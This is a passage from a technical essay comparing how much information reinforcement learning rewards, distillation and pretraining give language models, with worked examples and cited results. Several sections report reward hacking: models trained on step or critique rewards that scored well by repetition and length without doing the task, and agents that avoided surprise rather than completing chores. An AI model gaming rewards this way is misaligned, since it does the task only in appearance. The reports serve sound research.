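Millidge's main evidence that the objective matters, rather than the data, is that SFT on a model's own successes does worse than policy-gradient training. SFT gets a signal at every token, so it should do much better if only the number of bits mattered. But the calculation above predicts no difference on average if the answers come from the current model. This agrees with Song and colleagues' equivalence between the two methods and with a similar proof in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025). Any consistent gap must therefore come from something else, such as using answers from an earlier version of the model or the failures that SFT discards.

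Two controlled comparisons differ mainly in how often they sampled new answers for training. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, drew on about 860,000 maths problems and sampled new answers from the current model at every iteration. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, used a synthetic counting task with at most 100 training problems. The fine-tuned model in that study learned from answers the untrained model wrote in a single round of sampling or, in a second version, from three successive rounds.

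| Task and model | Source of the successful answers | Accuracy before training | After SFT on successes | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7 billion parameters | Current model, every iteration | 23.6% | 52.3%, or 56.1% with corrections | 56.3% |
| Counting, 4 billion parameters | Untrained model, once | 67.3% | 66.9% | 77.8% |
| Counting, 4 billion parameters | Latest model, three rounds | 67.3% | 70.1% | 77.8% |

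The corrections in the first row adjust for small differences between the model that generated an answer and the model being trained on it, and limit how far one batch can move the probabilities. GRPO normally includes both, so 56.1% is the fairer figure to compare with 56.3%. SFT improved faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 iterations, but GRPO later overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuned model's answers losing variety.

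Chaudhry found a much larger gap of 10.9 points, although SFT was tuned over 27 training runs and GRPO was not tuned. Three rounds of sampling closed 3.2 points of the gap, but this is suggestive at most, since evaluating the same model on a different machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points. Much of the remaining gap may come from the choice of problems. In one of the training sets, only 595 of the 7,961 successful answers came from hard problems, because the untrained model rarely solved them. GRPO gets no signal from a problem once all rollouts on it succeed, and most of its gains in that set were on hard problems.

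Failures also matter. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that judge code, compared SFT on fresh successes with a version of GRPO that also used failures but refreshed its samples less often. This version of GRPO did better at every model size. In *Follow the Winners* (2026), an agent that imitated the best one or two of its five attempts at the puzzle game Sokoban did about as well as GRPO. When it imitated the best three, its success rate rose to about 40% and then fell to zero, partly because the best three often included failures.

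Millidge is right that SFT on a model's own successes often does worse, but irrelevant tokens don't explain this well. The gap in maths almost disappeared when the answers were fresh, even though they contained just as many irrelevant tokens.

Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence against that explanation in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*. They saved the rollouts from 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning and trained a fresh copy of the starting model on them by next-token prediction. The copy received no rewards and trained on right and wrong answers alike. With one update per batch, in the original order, its scores on four benchmarks stayed on average within 0.2 to 1.1 points of the original run's. For this model, training repeatedly on only the last batch worked nearly as well. On a set of logic puzzles, that reduced the gap with the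 original run from 71.9 points to 0.9. A smaller model needed the last 50 batches to get that close.

A model learns nothing from its own samples without a reward, but these rollouts came from a model that rewards had already changed. Their token proportions differ from the copy's wherever reinforcement learning had shifted the original, and next-token prediction moves the copy towards them. The two models' incidental habits mostly match already, so they change the copy little on average. When Sheng and colleagues replayed the batches in reverse, the copy's accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back as training reached the early rollouts. Next-token prediction can therefore be very fast if it starts from a pretrained model and the text is well chosen.

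These results contradict Millidge's claim that the data can't explain the efficiency of reinforcement learning. They still leave a large role for the reward, because producing those late rollouts required training with it. Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into discovering a better distribution of answers, and much less into learning from it.

### How reward raises the share of rare long solutions

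*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case where this kind of discovery takes only a few rounds. The task, parity, is to compute the product of a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. Some training examples give a short solution, containing only the product. Others give a long solution, containing the running product after each number. For the input (−1, +1, −1), the short solution is +1 and the long one is −1, −1, +1.

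Let p be the share of long solutions in the training text. The model quickly learns to write these, because each step needs only the previous result and one more number. Finding the product in a single step is much harder, because changing any one of the d numbers reverses the answer. Researchers believe that the number of examples a network needs for this grows exponentially with d. After pretraining, the model therefore writes a correct long solution with probability p and otherwise guesses, which is right half the time. If it samples from its probabilities, its accuracy is p + (1 − p)/2, or 62.5% when a quarter of the solutions are long.

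Accuracy is much lower under greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token. A long solution begins with the first input number, and a short solution matches that number half the time by chance, so the first number is always the most probable opening. The solution then continues if it is a long one, which has probability p, and stops if it is a short one that happened to match, which has probability (1 − p)/2. Continuing is more probable only if p is greater than 1/3. Below that threshold, the model copies the first number and stops, which is correct only half the time.

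With d = 50 and p = 0.25, networks still performed at chance under greedy decoding after about ten million training sequences. The answer in each short solution still had a surprisal of about one bit, so these sequences supplied more than seven million bits that the networks could not use.

The theoretical analysis then applies the simplest form of reinforcement learning, in which the model samples solutions and trains only on the correct ones. All of the long solutions survive this selection, but only half of the short ones do. The share of long solutions therefore changes to

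p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p).

Equivalently, the odds of a long solution, p/(1 − p), double in each round. A share of 25% rises above the threshold to 40% after one round, and greedy accuracy jumps from chance to 100%. A share of 1% takes six rounds to cross the threshold, and a share of one in a million takes 19. In the experiments, GRPO produced the same rapid jump, and solutions grew from one token to 50.

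Next-token prediction alone would need either a larger share of long solutions in its training text or enough examples to learn the product in one step. Learning it in one step eventually worked for lists of 11 or 12 numbers, but this quickly becomes impractical as the lists get longer.

This supports Millidge's view that a few bits can be enough if they concern the right choice. At p = 0.25, the decision to always write the long solution takes only log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits to specify. But the proof uses SFT on the model's own successes, so the benefit comes from selecting answers by reward and doesn't depend on the policy-gradient formula.

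It also depends on a model that can already write correct long solutions. Reinforcement learning sometimes failed on parity when it began too early in pretraining. In a similar experiment on multiplying seven-digit numbers, with long solutions in 10% of the text, pretraining never taught the model the long method, so rewards had nothing to amplify. In Chaudhry's counting models, GRPO made single attempts more reliable but did not enlarge the set of problems the model could solve. With 64 attempts per problem, the model before GRPO solved 98.0% of 100 test problems at least once, and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%. Millidge accepts this limit and uses it to explain "mid-training", an intermediate stage of next-token prediction on text that resembles the target tasks, which developers use so that rollouts succeed often enough for rewards to work.

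### What the reward measures and how far the gains spread

A reward depends on what the grader checks, which may not be the task developers care about. Millidge sets this problem aside by assuming a perfectly specified reward. In the parity task, a grader that checks only the final answer rewards half of all guesses. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO with random rewards reduced accuracy from 67.3% to 47.7%, and rewards for merely stating a clear answer reduced it to 63.7%, though each figure comes from a single training run.

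In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the reward and the training prompts separately. Starting from a pretrained model with four billion parameters, they trained on 5,000 prompts, with rewards from either a program that checked final answers or a reward model trained on human preferences. The starting model scored 4.3% on a test of conversational quality. Training on maths problems with the checking program raised this to 29.9%, while training instead on conversations with the reward model raised it to 61.2%. Another model, trained on 46 times as many prompts with checkable answers, scored only 30.3%, so more rewards for correctness did not make up for the lack of rewards for good conversation.

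Gains may also be narrow, as Ord argued from DeepMind's game-playing systems. Patel suggests this could happen in language models because a crude method that fits one type of problem appears often in a model's samples, so rewards reinforce it. A more general strategy, such as stepping back to consider the best approach, appears too rarely to earn many rewards, and the crude method displaces it.

The evidence on narrowness is mixed. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 published models with their versions before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by 2.87 points on the kinds of task used in training and fell by 3.19 points on others. They also trained separate models on maths, code and general knowledge. Training on maths improved performance on code, and the reverse, but neither did much for subjects such as law and finance. Yin and colleagues, however, found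 that training on maths alone raised a coding score from 58.5% to 82.9%. Training on conversations raised accuracy on competition maths from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost as much as training on maths did.

The models' starting points may explain part of the difference. Yin and colleagues began with a model fresh from pretraining, which could still gain general habits such as working through a problem before answering. Hu and colleagues chose published models whose starting versions had already been trained beyond pretraining.

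The choice of training tasks also affects how well a model generalises. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates guaranteed minimum accuracies for models trained in one domain and tested in another. Training on maths raised the guaranteed minimum in every other domain, while training on database queries lowered it for maths. In *Gym-V* (2026), training on broad sets of visual tasks improved performance elsewhere, while training on narrow sets harmed it. A small number of reward bits can therefore produce broad improvements if the rewarded tasks teach habits that are useful in many others. Millidge adds that pretraining may not generalise especially far either, and only appears to because its text covers so many tasks.

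Ord's 3 bits per token and a reward's one bit per rollout measure uncertainty about different things, the next word of a text and success at a chosen task. Dividing one by the other compares how much a model learns only if both kinds of bit contribute to the same target. Rewards on maths problems add very little to a model's general knowledge of the world, however many it receives, and most of the surprise in ordinary text adds very little to its reliability on those problems. A useful comparison must count only the bits relevant to a chosen target, and the ratio will change with the target.

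## The view that sparse reward is a design choice

The limit of one bit per rollout applies to a 0/1 outcome reward. In the online debate about Schulman's post, the AI researcher Susan Zhang objected that this limit comes from the choice of reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. The policy-gradient formula also works with a different advantage for every token, so a developer who can score parts of a rollout as well as its result can get more information from the same number of tokens.

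### How much information token rewards can carry

Suppose that each of the T tokens in a rollout earns its own reward of 0 or 1. The earlier proof changes only in its last step, where the single reward gives way to T of them. With R again as the unknown rule that decides which answers succeed:

I(G; R) ≤ H(r₁, …, r_T, given the rollout) ≤ h(q₁) + … + h(q_T) ≤ T bits.

Here H is the joint uncertainty of the rewards, and q_t is the probability that token t earns a 1.

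A simple guessing task reaches this bound. The model guesses the results of ten hidden fair coin tosses and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess and 0 for each wrong one. Each toss has only two possible results, so a reward of 0 reveals the right one as surely as a reward of 1. The ten rewards therefore reveal all ten results, which is ten bits of information. A single reward for guessing all ten correctly would carry 0.011 bits on average, because the model has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of success.

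The rewards add up like this only if none of them can be predicted from the others. Copying one final grade to every token, or dividing it among the tokens by a formula, produces T numbers but still at most one bit. Real tasks usually fall between these extremes. In the earlier example of a 100-step task, the model gets each step right 90% of the time. If errors are independent and a grader checks every step, the grades carry up to 47 bits per rollout. If the grader stops at the first error, because later steps build on it, they carry up to 4.7 bits. An outcome reward for the same task carries about 0.0004 bits.

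### Grades for reasoning steps

A process reward model is a second model that scores each step of a solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), the best-known evidence for the approach, compared small reward models trained on step grades with others trained on one grade per solution, using between 1 and 200 sampled solutions per maths problem. Each reward model then chose from 500 finished answers, and the models trained on step grades chose better at every amount of data. However, the test did not use the step grades to train the model that wrote the answers.

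Two theoretical results about how many examples step grades save are compatible, although they seem to disagree. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) finds no inherent statistical advantage in step grades, as long as the data cover the relevant situations and actions well enough. But it counts two methods as equivalent if the numbers of examples they need differ by a factor no larger than a power of the number of steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives an advantage within that margin, which grows as n/ln n for a chain of n steps. That means about 6.7 times fewer examples for 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer for 100.

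The practical difficulty is getting grades worth learning from. DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1 and abandoned them. According to a case study of the project in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it is hard in general reasoning to define a step or to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also found that a model-based step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing the task well, and that the reward model then needs retraining. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the same problem with a reward model for helpfulness, which gave whole answers high ratings while performance on complex reasoning fell.

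*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a case of such hacking. The researchers trained a model to write critiques of answers and rewarded it for matching human critiques. Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques, and its responses became very long. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward declined. The researchers then had to tell the grader to check for repetition.

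### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation avoids the need to define steps. The model being trained, called the student, writes the rollouts, and a second model, the teacher, scores every token in them. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, sets out a version that needs only a small change to ordinary reinforcement learning code. The student samples a rollout. The teacher processes it once, which gives the probability the teacher would have assigned to each token. The advantage of a token is then

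advantage = ln p_teacher(token) − ln p_student(token),

and the policy-gradient update proceeds as usual. Averaged over the tokens the student might sample at that position, the advantage equals minus the reverse KL divergence between the two models, which is zero only when they agree. Each token's advantage ignores everything that comes after it, so training can use unfinished rollouts.

In the quadratic example, suppose the teacher gives "factor" a probability of 0.75, "expand" and "divide" 0.1 each, and "square" 0.05. If the student samples "expand", the advantage is ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61. If it samples "factor", the advantage is +1.61. One rollout in ten that starts with "expand" succeeds, so an outcome reward would sometimes give "expand" a positive advantage, whereas the advantage computed from the teacher is negative every time. But a penalty on "expand" still raises "divide" twice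 as much as "factor", even though the teacher gives "factor" a higher probability. Training on the teacher's full distribution at each position avoids this problem but takes more memory.

These scores measure agreement with the teacher, not correctness. In an example from Thinking Machines, the student answers a question about ice cubes in a frying pan by doing arithmetic and overlooks that ice melts. The teacher's probabilities penalize the tokens that begin the mistaken reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it follows predictably from what the student had already written.

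The scores are also very uneven. In *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation*, Ko, Abdali and colleagues (2026) found that most tokens receive an advantage close to zero, while a few large penalties can dominate the update and suppress plausible lines of reasoning too early. A rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore gets 10,000 scores, but most of them have little effect on the update.

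Even so, on-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen team in which reinforcement learning raised a model's score on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. But the distilled model also had access to a teacher's knowledge, so it's unclear from these figures how much of the reduction in GPU time came from having a score for every token.

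### Teaching a model what its own training had found

Thinking Machines designed a second experiment to make the comparison fairer. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an eight-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned, by reinforcement learning on a set of maths problems called DeepMath. They used rank-128 LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights fixed. The resulting model became the teacher. The student started from the same base model and also used rank-128 LoRA.

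Reinforcement learning had taken 70 steps to reach the teacher's AIME score. The student reached it in fewer than 10, and its reverse KL divergence from the teacher fell almost to zero. Thinking Machines reports that the student needed 7 to 10 times fewer steps and 50 to 100 times less compute.

By those two figures, each step also used roughly 7 to 10 times less compute. Reinforcement learning needed rollouts about as long as those in the final test so that the model would learn to finish within the limit. Distillation worked with shorter rollouts and much smaller batches, and Thinking Machines attributes the smaller batches to each rollout carrying more information. In a further run, the student trained on a single maths problem for 20 steps, with 256 rollouts per step, and still roughly matched the teacher on AIME. The problem can't have contained all that the student learned, so most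 of it must have come from the teacher's probabilities.

The experiment removes the advantage of a larger teacher, but it still compares finding a strategy with copying one. The student could stop after fewer than 10 steps only because another model had already trained for 70. A developer producing that strategy from scratch would need both runs. During the first run, the model had to try many small variations, learn from the rewards which ones helped, and pass through intermediate strategies. The teacher's probabilities describe only the final strategy. Thinking Machines makes the same distinction and suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute on search. The replay experiment by Sheng and colleagues supports this reading, since a fresh model also caught up quickly when it trained on late rollouts by next-token prediction, with no scores from a teacher.

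The runs therefore differed in how many scores each rollout received and in whether the strategy to be learned already existed, and the factor of 7 to 10 reflects both differences.

A cleaner test of density keeps the teacher fixed and varies how many of its scores the student uses. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with nine pairs of models in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*. The results below are for a student with 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher with 30 billion, averaged over three maths competitions.

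| Tokens that contribute to the update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 8.7% |
| One random token per rollout | 15.6% |
| The token with the most negative advantage | 26.8% |
| The token with the most positive advantage | 29.0% |
| All tokens | 27.5% |

Training on one well-chosen token worked about as well as training on thousands. For each of the nine pairs, at least one method that used at most about 0.1% of the tokens matched or beat full distillation. This weakens the idea that distillation works because it supplies a score at every position. It doesn't show that a single score is enough, though, because finding the token with the most extreme score requires the teacher's scores for all of them, and picking one position out of about 4,000 takes about 12 bits. When the token was chosen at random, which needs no such search, the student got only about a third of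 the full gain.

### The same model with the answer in view

Often no better model is available to act as the teacher. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as both student and teacher. The student receives only the problem, while the teacher, a frozen copy of the model, also receives a worked solution. The student generates the rollout, and the teacher supplies only a full distribution over the next token at each position. Training moves the student's distribution towards the teacher's. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this method solved 84.1% of the problems in one competition within eight attempts, compared with 82.1% when the update used only the sampled tokens.

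The method did at least as well as GRPO using one rollout per problem, of up to 1,024 tokens, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average score on three competitions rose from 61.8% to a peak of 64.8%, compared with 64.0% for GRPO. For the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, it rose from 37.1% to 43.4%, compared with 37.7% for GRPO. GRPO was at a disadvantage with the smallest model because within 100 steps more than half of its batches contained no differences in reward.

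Later work casts doubt on whether the worked solution was responsible. Qwen3 models can either write a long passage of reasoning before they answer or skip it. Zhao and colleagues had the student skip it while the teacher ran in reasoning mode, which gave the teacher a second advantage. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, separated the two advantages by hiding the solution from some teachers. When they tested the students without the reasoning passage, those whose teachers had seen only the problem scored higher than the others at all three model sizes, by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points, although the smallest difference could be due to chance. The students seem to have learned to reason more in their ordinary answers, which they could have learned without any solutions.

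Qiu and Agarwal also examined why the solution added so little. Having it raised the four-billion-parameter teacher's accuracy on a set of hard problems from 1% to 64%. But teachers with the solution noticed a mistake in a partial answer only 13% to 26% of the time. A teacher that knows the right answer can therefore still give poor guidance on where the student went wrong.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about SDPO, a related method, in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* SDPO's teacher is given a successful rollout and any error messages from running the code. The original tests of SDPO used the same programming problems for training and evaluation. On new problems, GRPO raised three models' scores by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points, while SDPO lowered them by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9.

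For a single prompt, an ideal teacher would multiply the student's probability of each complete, correct answer by the same factor, then rescale the probabilities of all answers to sum to one. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that distillation from this teacher moves the weights, on average, in exactly the direction of the policy gradient for a 0/1 reward. The teacher's scores for individual tokens would then serve the same goal as the outcome reward. On Qwen3 models, however, the gradients from real self-teachers matched the policy gradient on unseen problems less closely than GRPO's did, and often pointed away from it.

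Self-distillation can damage models that already reason at length. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, cites relative losses of up to 17%. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) attributes such losses to the model no longer expressing uncertainty. A teacher that can see the solution gives a low probability to words such as "wait", but a student without the solution may need them to catch its mistakes.

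### Rewarding thoughts that help to predict text

*RLP* takes its reward from ordinary text. The model reads part of a document and writes a short passage of reasoning, called a thought, before predicting the next token. The reward is

ln p(next token, given the text and the thought) − ln p̄(next token, given the text alone),

where p̄ comes from a slowly updated average of recent versions of the model. If the next word is "factor", a thought that raises its probability from 0.15 to 0.60 earns ln 4, or +1.39. A thought that lowers it to 0.05 earns −1.10. The algorithm compares several thoughts for the same position, much as GRPO compares rollouts, and updates only the tokens of the thoughts. Over many texts, the average reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy loss that the thoughts bring about, so no separate checking program is necessary.

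The method raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%, while continued pretraining on the same text raised it to 30.9%. After both models went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the model trained with the method scored 42.5% and the one with continued pretraining scored 39.9%.

*RLP* calls its reward dense because every position in a text can provide one. In the experiments, however, the researchers used one random position per document, and all the tokens of a thought shared a single advantage, so per generated token this is an outcome reward on a short rollout. Unlike a grade for a maths answer, which has two possible values, it can take many, and its information comes from the next word of an existing text, as in pretraining.

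### When extra rewards do harm

Adding rewards can also make training fail. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on tasks such as ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Success earned 10 points and failure 0. At each step the agent also predicted features of its next observation, and earned a reward when its accuracy rose. These added rewards could total at most 0.1 per episode, but all eleven runs that kept them under standard GRPO collapsed. In ALFWorld the agents ended with perfect predictions and a success rate of zero, because they had learned to stay where nothing surprising happened.

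The cause was GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When every rollout in a group fails, the main rewards are identical and only the prediction rewards differ. Write rollout i's prediction reward as λs_i, where λ is the small weight that is supposed to keep it minor. Then

advantage = (λs_i − λs̄) / (λσ) = (s_i − s̄) / σ,

where s̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the s values. The weight λ cancels. For example, four failed rollouts with prediction rewards of 0.01, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.03 receive advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, just as they would if the rewards were a hundred times larger. Wang varied λ tenfold, and every run still collapsed.

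Without the division, the agent with prediction rewards succeeded 51.6% of the time, close to the 52.6% of an agent that had neither the division nor the prediction rewards. The collapse therefore came from how GRPO handled the extra reward, not from dense rewards in general. The extra reward gave the agent accurate information at every step about what it would see next, but this had little bearing on whether it completed the chore, so the reward didn't help.

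### When a single grade works better

A dense signal from a poor source can be worse than a sparse signal from a good one. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, using a fixed set of problems with checkable answers. They used GRPO on these problems to train either a small student directly or a larger teacher, which they then distilled into the student. As a control, they also distilled from the larger teacher as it was before this training. In distillation, the student first learned from the teacher's rollouts, and then the teacher scored the student's own rollouts.

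| Student | Test | GRPO on the student | Distillation from the teacher before GRPO | Distillation from the teacher after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Maths | 75.9% | 71.5% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Maths | 59.8% | 55.4% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Code | 87.9% | 87.5% | 91.2% |

The order was the same in all three families, though on code the difference between GRPO and the untrained teacher was within the margin of error. Training on per-token scores from a larger teacher worked no better than training on one grade per rollout until the teacher had also learned from such grades. Sang and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards work best on a model strong enough to discover better behaviour, and dense scores work best for transferring that behaviour to a smaller model. Their comparison holds the number of labelled problems constant, but training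 the larger teacher uses additional compute.

Sparse rewards became useful to the student again after distillation. In a separate test, the 1.7-billion-parameter model learned from the teacher on half of the problems and then trained with GRPO on the other half, which raised its score from 75.4% to 78.5%. Further training on the problems it had already used added only 0.3 points.

The term "reinforcement learning tokens" therefore covers several kinds of training. Ord's figure of less than 0.0001 bits per token applies to long rollouts that receive a single grade for success or failure. Ten thousand tokens generated for on-policy distillation receive ten thousand scores, and the same number generated for *RLP* would receive a separate score for each short thought. The source of the information also differs. A program that checks answers indicates only whether the model succeeded. A teacher's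 probabilities also pass on habits that the teacher may have learned from human text, and *RLP* takes its rewards from such text directly. A token total for reinforcement learning is therefore of little use for estimating how much a model learned, or how much of that came from people, unless the source of the rewards is also given.

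## How noisy the two gradients are

A bit count limits how much information an update can contain, but training also depends on how reliably the updates point in a useful direction. Each text or rollout gives a random estimate of the average update. The gradient variance is the average squared distance between these estimates and the average update. The signal-to-noise ratio is the squared length of the average update divided by this variance.

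Averaging n independent samples divides the variance by n. If the ratio of squared signal to variance is 1/100 for one sample, averaging 100 samples makes the signal and noise equally large. The batch's update then typically points about 45 degrees away from the true direction. Researchers call the number of samples needed for this equality the gradient noise scale.

### Why noise grows with the length of a rollout

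The policy-gradient update from a rollout of T tokens is the advantage times the sum of T score vectors. The squared length of that sum consists of the squared lengths of the separate vectors plus a cross term for every pair. The cross terms vanish on average. Given the earlier tokens, the next score vector averages to zero over the tokens the model might sample, so it has no tendency to point along the earlier ones or against them. This leaves

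average of |s₁ + … + s_T|² = average of |s₁|² + … + average of |s_T|²,

which grows in proportion to T if the tokens are similar. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, compare this growth to a random walk.

Jang said in a podcast that the variance grows with the square of the sequence length T, but corrected this in the errata. According to the errata, the variance consists of T variance terms and T(T − 1)/2 covariance terms, and grows quadratically only in the worst case, such as when every pair of tokens has a positive covariance. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) prove a tighter limit for a single reward between 0 and 1. The square of such a reward is at most 1, so multiplying by the reward can't increase the average squared magnitude of the summed token gradients, and the variance is at most a constant times T.

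In a toy case, each of the T tokens in a rollout is a fifty-fifty choice between two options, and only one of these choices affects the result. Rollouts with the better option at that token succeed with probability 1/2 + D/2, and the others with probability 1/2 − D/2, so D is the gap in pass rate. With a baseline of 0.5, the advantage is +0.5 or −0.5, so its square is 0.25. Each score vector at the logits is (+0.5, −0.5) or the reverse, with a squared length of 0.5. The variance of the gradient is therefore about 0.25 × 0.5 × T, or T/8.

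The irrelevant tokens contribute nothing to the average update. At the decisive token, the better option gets an average push of +D/4 and the worse one −D/4, so the squared length of the average update is D²/8. Then

signal-to-noise ratio per rollout = (D²/8) / (T/8) = D²/T.

For T = 10,000 and D = 0.1, the ratio is one in a million. Parity takes a million rollouts, or 10 billion tokens.

In this example, the update from a batch of 512 rollouts, the size R1-Zero used, would typically point almost 89 degrees away from the true direction. Training can still succeed because the noise mostly cancels over successive batches while the signal adds up, but each step has to be small. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) derives the best learning rate by minimizing an upper bound on the final loss. For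 a batch with a signal-to-noise ratio of R, it is R/(1 + R) times the noise-free rate. This is half the noise-free rate when signal and noise are equal, and about one two-thousandth of it for the 512 rollouts.

The result D²/T depends on several assumptions and describes noise in the whole gradient vector. The noise in a single parameter need not grow with T. Each of the two logits at the decisive token has an average gradient of size D/4 and a variance of about 1/16, so its ratio is D², and about 100 rollouts are enough at any length. Most real weights fall between these cases because each affects many tokens, but not equally.

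The calculation also assumes that every token is a toss-up. Li, Xu and colleagues give the squared length of a score vector at the logits as

1 − 2p(sampled token) + Σ p(v)²,

which averages to 1 − Σ p(v)² over the tokens that the model might sample. For a fifty-fifty choice the average is 0.5, and for a choice between probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 it is about 0.02. If nine tokens in ten were that predictable, a rollout of 10,000 tokens would be only as noisy as one with about 1,360 toss-ups, and parity would take about 136,000 rollouts. Length alone is therefore a poor guide. Li, Xu and colleagues found that rollouts of the same length differed widely in the total of these squared lengths, and that longer rollouts in a group sometimes had lower totals than shorter ones.

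The signal is stronger if more than one token matters, but a single 0/1 grade limits how much stronger. For independent fifty-fifty choices, the squared gaps of all the tokens add up to at most 1, by Bessel's inequality. The ratio per rollout is therefore at most about 1/T, so parity takes at least about 10,000 rollouts when each is 10,000 tokens long.

Wei and colleagues measured the effect of episode length in two simulated control tasks, using small networks instead of language models. When they raised the number of actions per episode from 5 to 200, GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 533 for a pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for a running robot. The noise scale therefore grew about 41-fold and 28-fold for a 40-fold increase in length, roughly as the linear rule predicts.

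### The same calculation for text

Suppose a context is followed by one of two tokens, the first of them 60% of the time, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The first token's logit gets a push of +0.5 when that token follows and −0.5 when the other does. The average push is 0.1, and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. It takes 0.24/0.1², or 24, occurrences for the standard deviation of the averaged push to fall to the size of its mean.

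The figure of 24 occurrences includes the noise at only one position, while the figure of a million rollouts includes the noise from all 10,000 tokens, so the two are not directly comparable. The table compares the two gradients on the same basis. In the second row, the other 9,999 positions of the document are toss-ups that the model already predicts correctly. The third row assumes that the same contexts recur in every document.

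| Noise and signal counted | Text, with an error of 0.1 in the model's probability | Rollouts with a 0/1 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only the logits at one useful position | 24 occurrences | About 100 rollouts, if D = 0.1 |
| All 10,000 positions, one of them useful | About 250,000 documents | About 1 million rollouts, if D = 0.1 |
| All 10,000 positions, all of them useful | 24 documents | At least about 10,000 rollouts |

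In the first two rows, the two kinds of training differ only by a factor of four, and that factor depends on the arbitrary choice of 0.1 for both the error and the gap. Length makes a real difference in the third row. In next-token prediction, each position has its own observed token, so the signal can grow along with the noise as the text gets longer. In reinforcement learning, one grade for a whole rollout provides a limited amount of signal, while every additional uncertain token adds noise.

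Real documents don't repeat the same 10,000 contexts, and a network carries over only part of what it learns from one context to another, so pretraining needs far more than 24 documents. How many more depends on how well the network generalizes.

### Why unpredictable text comes to dominate

The signal in text weakens as the model improves. In the example, the average push shrinks towards zero while the variance stays at 0.24. The variance stays the same because the model's probability is the same each time the context occurs, and subtracting a constant from the observed result changes only the average.

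| Model's probability for the token (true frequency 0.6) | Average push | Variance | Occurrences needed for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 24 |
| 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 2,400 |
| 0.599 | 0.001 | 0.24 | 240,000 |

As the model learns predictable tokens, their gradients fall to zero, and so does the noise they add. Late in pretraining, most of the noise therefore comes from unpredictable text, such as what follows "Bob likes" when nothing earlier gives a clue. Even a perfect model would get a large gradient at such a position every time, but these gradients would average to zero, so they would add noise without teaching the model anything.

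Dwarkesh Patel described this as the variance exploding towards the end of pretraining. A reader, who supplied the example of Bob, replied that the variance doesn't increase and that the change is in the signal-to-noise ratio. The calculation supports the reader. At the logits, the total variance should even fall a little as the model masters the predictable tokens, but the signal falls much faster. (The variance at the weights could also change if the network becomes more or less sensitive to them.)

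### Baselines and group averages

In reinforcement learning, a baseline reduces the noise by making the multiplier smaller. If the score vectors of successes and failures are equally long on average, the noise is proportional to the average squared multiplier. That average is the pass rate p with a raw 0/1 reward, and p(1 − p) when the pass rate is subtracted as a baseline. The baseline therefore reduces the noise tenfold at a pass rate of 90% and by half at 50%, but by only 1% at a pass rate of 1%. The baseline doesn't change how the noise grows with length.

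The pass rate isn't always the best baseline. Huang and colleagues show that the variance is lowest when the baseline is an average of the rewards, each weighted by the squared length of its rollout's score vector. Suppose that half of all rollouts succeed, and that the squared length is 50 for successes and 100 for failures. The best baseline is then 50/150, or 0.33, instead of 0.5. The lower baseline moves the advantage of failures, which have longer score vectors, closer to zero, and this reduces the average squared update from 18.75 to 16.67.

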